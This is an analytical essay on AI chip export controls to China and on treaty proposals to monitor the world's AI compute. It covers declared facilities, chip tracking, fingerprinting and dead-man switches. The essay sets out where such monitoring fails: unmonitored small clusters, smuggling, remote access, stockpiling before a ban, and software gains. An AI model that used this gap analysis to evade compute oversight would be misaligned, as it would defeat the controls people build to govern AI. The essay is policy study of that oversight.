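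The number of chips matters more than their generation. If all 879,000 approved chips had been H200s and had arrived, they would have added about 6% to the world's computing power in early 2026. If growth continued, they would have made up less than 2% of the total by the end of the year. The 3.4 million chips that companies asked for would have made up about 7% of that year-end total, enough for several very large clusters. So a sale that is small compared with the world's stock can still help one developer a great deal.

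The success of export controls also depends on whether the United States wants to preserve a lead or prevent a particular capability. Several Chinese internet companies each received about 10,000 H200s in 2026. A batch of that size does not threaten a leader with hundreds of thousands of newer chips, but it has almost five times the peak speed of the cluster that trained DeepSeek-V3. A ban on the newest chips is therefore too late to prevent a capability that needs a model the size of DeepSeek-V3.

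### Why the test is not clean

China was never fully cut off, so its record is better evidence about controls that let some chips through than about a complete cutoff. Chinese companies had about seven months to buy H800s before the second rule, and then bought H20s in large numbers until April 2025. The models they trained in those years show that a developer can do well with weakened chips and a stockpile, but they don't show how it would do with a stockpile alone.

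Smuggling adds an unknown number of newer chips. CNAS estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with 140,000 as the middle figure. The House Foreign Affairs Committee also alleged that some of Nvidia's licence requests relied on possible fronts for smugglers. According to 方, sellers in Shenzhen told reporters in late 2026 that B300 servers were out of stock, so buyers had to buy H200s, H100s or A100s instead. Enforcement evidently limited the supply of the newest chips much more than that of older ones.

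Remote access may have mattered even more for the largest companies. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in South-East Asian data centres. The chips there don't appear in counts of China's stock. The United States controlled where new chips went but not who used them, so a Chinese model trained in those data centres is not evidence that old chips can keep up.

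DeepSeek designed its training methods partly around the H800's slow links between chips, so the controls may have encouraged some of the software progress that offset them. But DeepSeek publishes much of its work, and American developers can use the same methods on better chips. Software that everyone can use helps China reach a given capability sooner, but it doesn't close the gap with the United States.

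China's own import limits distort the test in the other direction. Some of the shortage in 2026 arose because Chinese officials blocked chips that the US government had approved, so American policy can't account for all of the high prices.

Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that any gap created by export controls will last, and point to Britain's failure to keep its textile machinery from spreading abroad during the industrial revolution. The comparison is fair over decades. But skilled workers could take much of their knowledge of textile machines abroad, whereas a modern fab depends on thousands of specialised suppliers. And many advocates of chip controls hope only to gain a few years.

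The November 2026 rules may be a better test, because they closed remote access just as Nvidia stopped its licensed shipments. If Washington enforces them and Beijing keeps limiting imports, Chinese developers will depend far more on the chips they already have and on what Huawei can make. Any widening of the model gap would probably appear in 2027 or later, since developers can still finish models they began on rented chips and use up their stockpiles.

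## Policy proposals and the chips that already exist

The American controls limit how many chips Chinese companies can add to their stock, but let them keep the chips they have. Anyone drafting a broader agreement has to decide whether to leave existing chips alone too. If old chips soon stopped mattering, inspectors could monitor only the factories. The most detailed draft so far covers existing chips from the start. Proposals that rely on new chips replacing old ones could take up to a decade to cover most of the stock.

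### A draft agreement that starts with existing chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains a draft treaty meant to stop anyone from building AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what DeepSeek-V3 took. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from inspectors.

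Article V would require each country, within 120 days, to find every existing cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s and bring it into a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Three ordinary eight-GPU servers in one building would exceed the limit. Large data centres could stay where they are, under the same owners. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a larger centre and use them remotely.

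Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly because of how long an illegal run would take. At half their peak 8-bit speed, 16 H100s need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴. At that speed, 1,000 H100s would reach the banned level in 12 days. Such a cluster held less than 0.01% of the world's AI computing power in early 2026. Its share will keep shrinking as factories make more chips, without making the run any slower.

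Scher and colleagues use this reasoning to answer the objection that new chips will soon far outnumber the old ones. They reply that "risk derives from the absolute number of unmonitored chips", not from their share of the total. Dilution can keep a rival from catching up with the leaders, but it doesn't stop a small group from training a model of a fixed size.

The draft doesn't rely on chips ageing either. Owners would have to treat broken, surplus and retired chips as working ones until inspectors certified their destruction, and could not salvage parts without permission. This rule would have little purpose if obsolete chips were harmless. It would also stop owners from quietly switching retired chips back on if computing became scarce.

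Article VI covers new chips. Inspectors would follow them from the fab, through packaging and sale, to a declared facility, and track the fast memory that goes with them. A factory where inspectors could not do this would have to stop making AI chips until they could.

A stricter agreement could allow only enough production to replace chips that fail. If recent trends continue, the world will have about 50 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. Replacing the failures in that stock would take 500,000 a year at an annual failure rate of 1%, or 4.5 million at 9%. Inspectors would need to see each failed chip destroyed, or owners could claim replacements for chips that still worked.

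The draft leaves a large risk because a country that abandoned the agreement would still have its chips and could quickly start a banned training run. Scher and colleagues think a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if the coalition destroyed the chips and the factories instead, but they accept the shorter warning time so that people can keep using today's AI models. In their view, control of new production would therefore provide little protection in the first months after a country broke away.

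Inspectors might not be able to find everything the draft covers. Data centres with 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide, and intelligence agencies could probably find those with 10,000. Scher and colleagues are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect those below 100 to be quite difficult to find. The 16-chip limit is far below the size they are confident could be detected. For small clusters, they would rely on sales records, compulsory reporting, interviews with technicians and rewards for whistleblowers.

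### Why new chips are easier to track

In *The Closing Window*, a paper from the same institute, Barnett (2026) judges that governments could track new chips much more easily than chips already sold. Production is concentrated in a few firms, but after a sale chips may pass through smugglers who keep no formal records, or end up in military data centres that governments won't open to foreigners. A government that has found all its own chips must still convince its rivals that it isn't hiding any.

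This is good evidence for premise 4, that governments can control new production. But it doesn't show that they can ignore old chips, because every chip that leaves a factory untracked becomes an old chip that inspectors will struggle to find.

Governments should therefore start tracking production early. If the stock keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, a government that began tracking one year before an agreement would already know where about 70% of the world's AI computing power was, and one that began two years before would know where 91% was. Most of the searching would then be done before the 120 days began, though the rest would still amount to millions of H100-equivalents.

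Barnett warns that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand to have unmonitored computing power once it began. A production limit announced a year ahead could therefore increase the stock of chips it doesn't cover.

Old chips would matter even more if someone had already trained a dangerous model. Barnett notes that a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. Chips too slow or too scattered for frontier training could still run that model, so inspectors would have to look for far smaller and more numerous clusters.

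### Waiting for chips with safeguards

Other proposals build the safeguards into the chips. In Shavit's scheme, each chip would save a fingerprint, at random moments, of the model it holds in memory. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips and check the fingerprints against the developer's training records. With 10 million chips in the world, they would need to examine about 77,000 a year to have a 90% chance of catching any training run of 10²⁵ operations within a month of its end.

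A cheat could still hide a training run on chips outside the scheme. Running at 40% of their peak speed for 100 days, 10,000 unmonitored H100s could do more than eleven times the computing that went into DeepSeek-V3. Shavit expected this gap to narrow as old chips lost importance, but, as with the 1,000-chip cluster, its size depends on how many of them remain in use.

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposed a security module that would stop a chip from working unless it had up-to-date software and a valid operating licence. Leading chips already have many of the necessary parts, but their makers did not design those parts to resist a government that has the hardware in its own laboratory. Engineers at the leading firms would need 18 months to four years to strengthen the parts. In the meantime, manufacturers could add a weaker licence to exported chips through a software update,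 though Scher and colleagues point out that owners might not install it.

Petrie (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security circuits across each chip. Each would work as a dead man's switch, enabling essential parts of the chip only if it had recently received authorisation. Petrie chose this design because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown, shielded place. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) estimates that 10,000 of these circuits would occupy less than 1% of an H100's area.

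If such a switch worked, regulators would not need to know how quickly chips age, because they could let any chip's licence expire. Controlling production today would give them control over the stock later. But the switch has to be built in at the factory, so it would not cover chips that already exist.

How long existing chips would matter depends on how quickly they are replaced. Ansari reports that Aarne, Fist and Withers, in their CNAS study, allowed four years after development for secure chips to become widespread enough. Scher and colleagues cite the same figure. They think engineers could add safeguards to old chips in one to two years, but only if inspectors already knew where the chips were.

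Four years is a reasonable guess if owners replace chips about that often, but a poor one if they keep them longer. The table assumes that every new chip has the safeguards from a certain date and that owners retire all chips at the same age. It shows the results for three economic lives, and only the second column includes the 18 months to four years of development.

| Economic life | From start of development until the last unprotected chip retires | Protected share of computing power after four years, if output is constant | Protected share after four years, if output doubles every year | Unprotected computing power still in use after four years, if output doubles every year |
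|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 4.5 to 7 years | 100% | 100% | None |
| 6 years | 7.5 to 10 years | 67% | 95% | 76% of the original amount |
| 9 years | 10.5 to 13 years | 44% | 94% | 97% of the original amount |

If chips last six years and output doubles every year, secure chips would provide 95% of the world's computing power after the estimated four years, but three-quarters of the unprotected computing power would still be running. That might be enough for enforcing export controls, the near-term use that CNAS had in mind, since a smuggler's customers would be stuck with ageing chips while everyone else bought newer ones, but not for a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations.

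A production limit would slow the spread of secure chips, as the constant-output column shows, and a complete halt would prevent it. Governments that rely on turnover to replace existing chips with secure ones therefore need factories to keep running until the replacement is complete, which would make it harder to slow AI down in the meantime.

Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on these mechanisms by late 2025, nearly two years after the CNAS study. They used a longer development estimate, two to five years, for chips that could withstand a capable government that feared being caught. Ansari adds that the safeguards a treaty would need most, such as reliable counters of how much computing a chip has done, are among the least developed. Chipmaking could spread to more countries before these safeguards are ready.

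### A non-proliferation treaty for chips

Of the policy proposals, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) depends most openly on obsolescence. It proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Only countries that regulated frontier AI to an agreed standard could import the most advanced chips.

The scheme has four phases. First, governments would give each advanced chip an identity number and record its owner, beginning with reports from six companies, including NVIDIA, TSMC and Microsoft. Second, they would audit suppliers at random to find out where chips had gone missing. Third, they would require security features in new chips, and fourth, they would withhold chips from countries outside the agreement.

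Belfield argues that such countries could not get around this by stockpiling, because older generations are "quickly out of date in a matter of years or even months". "Months" is hard to defend, since chips designed since 2017 have typically remained in use for frontier training for almost four years after release, and customers were still paying for six-year-old A100s in 2026. "Years" is closer to the evidence, at least while better chips keep arriving.

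But the scheme doesn't depend on chips aging as fast as Belfield suggests, because dilution alone would leave outsiders behind. Belfield thought developers might carry out training runs 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's by 2030, using tens of millions of H100-equivalents. A country that had stockpiled enough chips to train ten GPT-4s would fall far short of that.

But it could still train the ten GPT-4s, so the agreement would protect a lead better than it would prevent a particular capability. Belfield accepts part of this, writing that the case for such institutions would be much weaker if algorithms improved greatly or developers learned to train across scattered clusters.

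### Whether the location of factories matters

A more sceptical view is that policy on chip production matters much less than all these proposals assume. Fabs take years to build, so if extremely powerful AI arrives within two or three years, one that a government subsidises today will open too late. If AI develops gradually, chips will flow to whoever can earn the most from them, through smugglers, middlemen or rented data centres. A ban would then act like a tax, and the countries that gained most from AI would be those that used it widely, wherever the chips came from.

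The argument leaves out the years in between. A ban on selling chips can start to affect a country's models within about two years, and a ban on selling chipmaking machines within about five. Many forecasters expect transformative AI during or after that period. Advanced chips are also harder to replace than ordinary commodities because so few firms can make them.

China's experience partly supports both sides. Its developers got chips through smugglers and foreign data centres, but buyers of the newest servers paid five to six times the American price, so the controls worked like a very heavy tax. The sceptical argument is therefore much stronger against subsidies for building factories at home than against export controls, which only restrict who may buy from factories that already exist.

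### When software does the work of new chips

Better software is a bigger problem for the claim than smuggling because it can make every existing chip more useful. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The range is wide because researchers measure progress in different ways, but even a 3-fold annual drop has large effects.

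Suppose a developer has a fixed stock of N chips, and software improves by a factor of a each year. After t years, the stock can do what a larger stock could have done with the original software:

**Equivalent stock = N × aᵗ**

With 100,000 H100-equivalents and threefold progress each year, the developer can do the work of 300,000 after one year, 900,000 after two and 2.7 million after three. If 9% of the chips failed each year, the remaining ones could still do the work of about 2 million after three years.

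A capability might at first require 10 million H100-equivalents, a hundred times what the developer has. It would come within reach after 4.2 years if progress were threefold a year, after two years if it were tenfold, and after just over a year if it were sixtyfold.

Better software makes models cheaper to run as well as to train. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) tracked the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming between April 2024 and late 2025. The price fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year. The paper then looked only at models that anyone can run, where competition keeps profit margins low, and removed the effect of cheaper hardware. The remaining improvement was about threefold a year, which the paper attributed to better algorithms.

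Old chips may not get the full benefit, and the gains are uneven. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell about 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores on a difficult science test but only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

None of this helps the owner of a fixed stock catch up, because the leaders can use better software too. A leader that started with the same 100,000 chips and expanded its stock 3.3-fold a year, as fast as the world total has grown, would have about 3.6 million chips after three years. With the better software, they would do the work of 97 million. The leader would then be 36 times ahead by this measure, even though the owner of the fixed stock would have become 27 times as capable.

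The gap looks much smaller when measured in time. The leader would have passed 2.7 million H100-equivalents after about 17 months, so the other developer gets there 19 months later. Each further year adds about six months to the delay. Selective denial would have preserved the lead, but by the end of year three it would not have stopped the other developer from gaining a capability that needed 2.7 million H100-equivalents at the start.

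A general production limit has a related weakness. If all chip production stopped, the leader in this example would no longer expand its chip stock 3.3-fold a year. Its effective computing power would then grow 3-fold a year instead of 9.9-fold, because better software would still get more out of its existing chips.

Inspectors would also have more to do each year. If 16 H100s are the largest cluster a country can safely leave unmonitored today, at threefold annual progress a single H100 would be too large after two and a half years. Shavit's 77,000 inspections a year would have to rise to about 2 million after three years to catch runs that produced equally capable models. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own.

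This is why Scher and colleagues would restrict AI research as well as chips, though they call such restrictions "normally a bad idea". They believe that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, so governments could keep track of them through interviews and intelligence work. Barnett thinks governments would need some limits on research to hold AI back for more than a few months. None of them expects chip controls to be enough to enforce a halt, even if the controls cover every chip in the world.

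Software progress might slow without new chips, however, because developers need computing power to find better methods. They find them by running experiments, and they have to test promising ideas at scale because some that work in small models fail in large ones. The threefold estimate comes from years when developers' computing power was growing rapidly. If a threefold gain took two years instead of one, the stock of 100,000 would do the work of only about 520,000 after three years.

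The reply is plausible, and it fits the complaint from Alibaba's Justin Lin that serving customers left his team too little computing power for research. But it applies much better to a general limit on new chips than to a limit on selected countries. When only one country loses access, developers elsewhere keep experimenting and publish many of their results, which that country can use without running the experiments itself.

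Even under a general limit, developers could still increase their research computing. A company that used a quarter of its chips for experiments could quadruple that amount by no longer serving customers, and each experiment would need less computing as methods improved. Barnett also warns that models able to automate AI research could drive rapid progress simply by running. Those models could run on chips bought years before the limit began.
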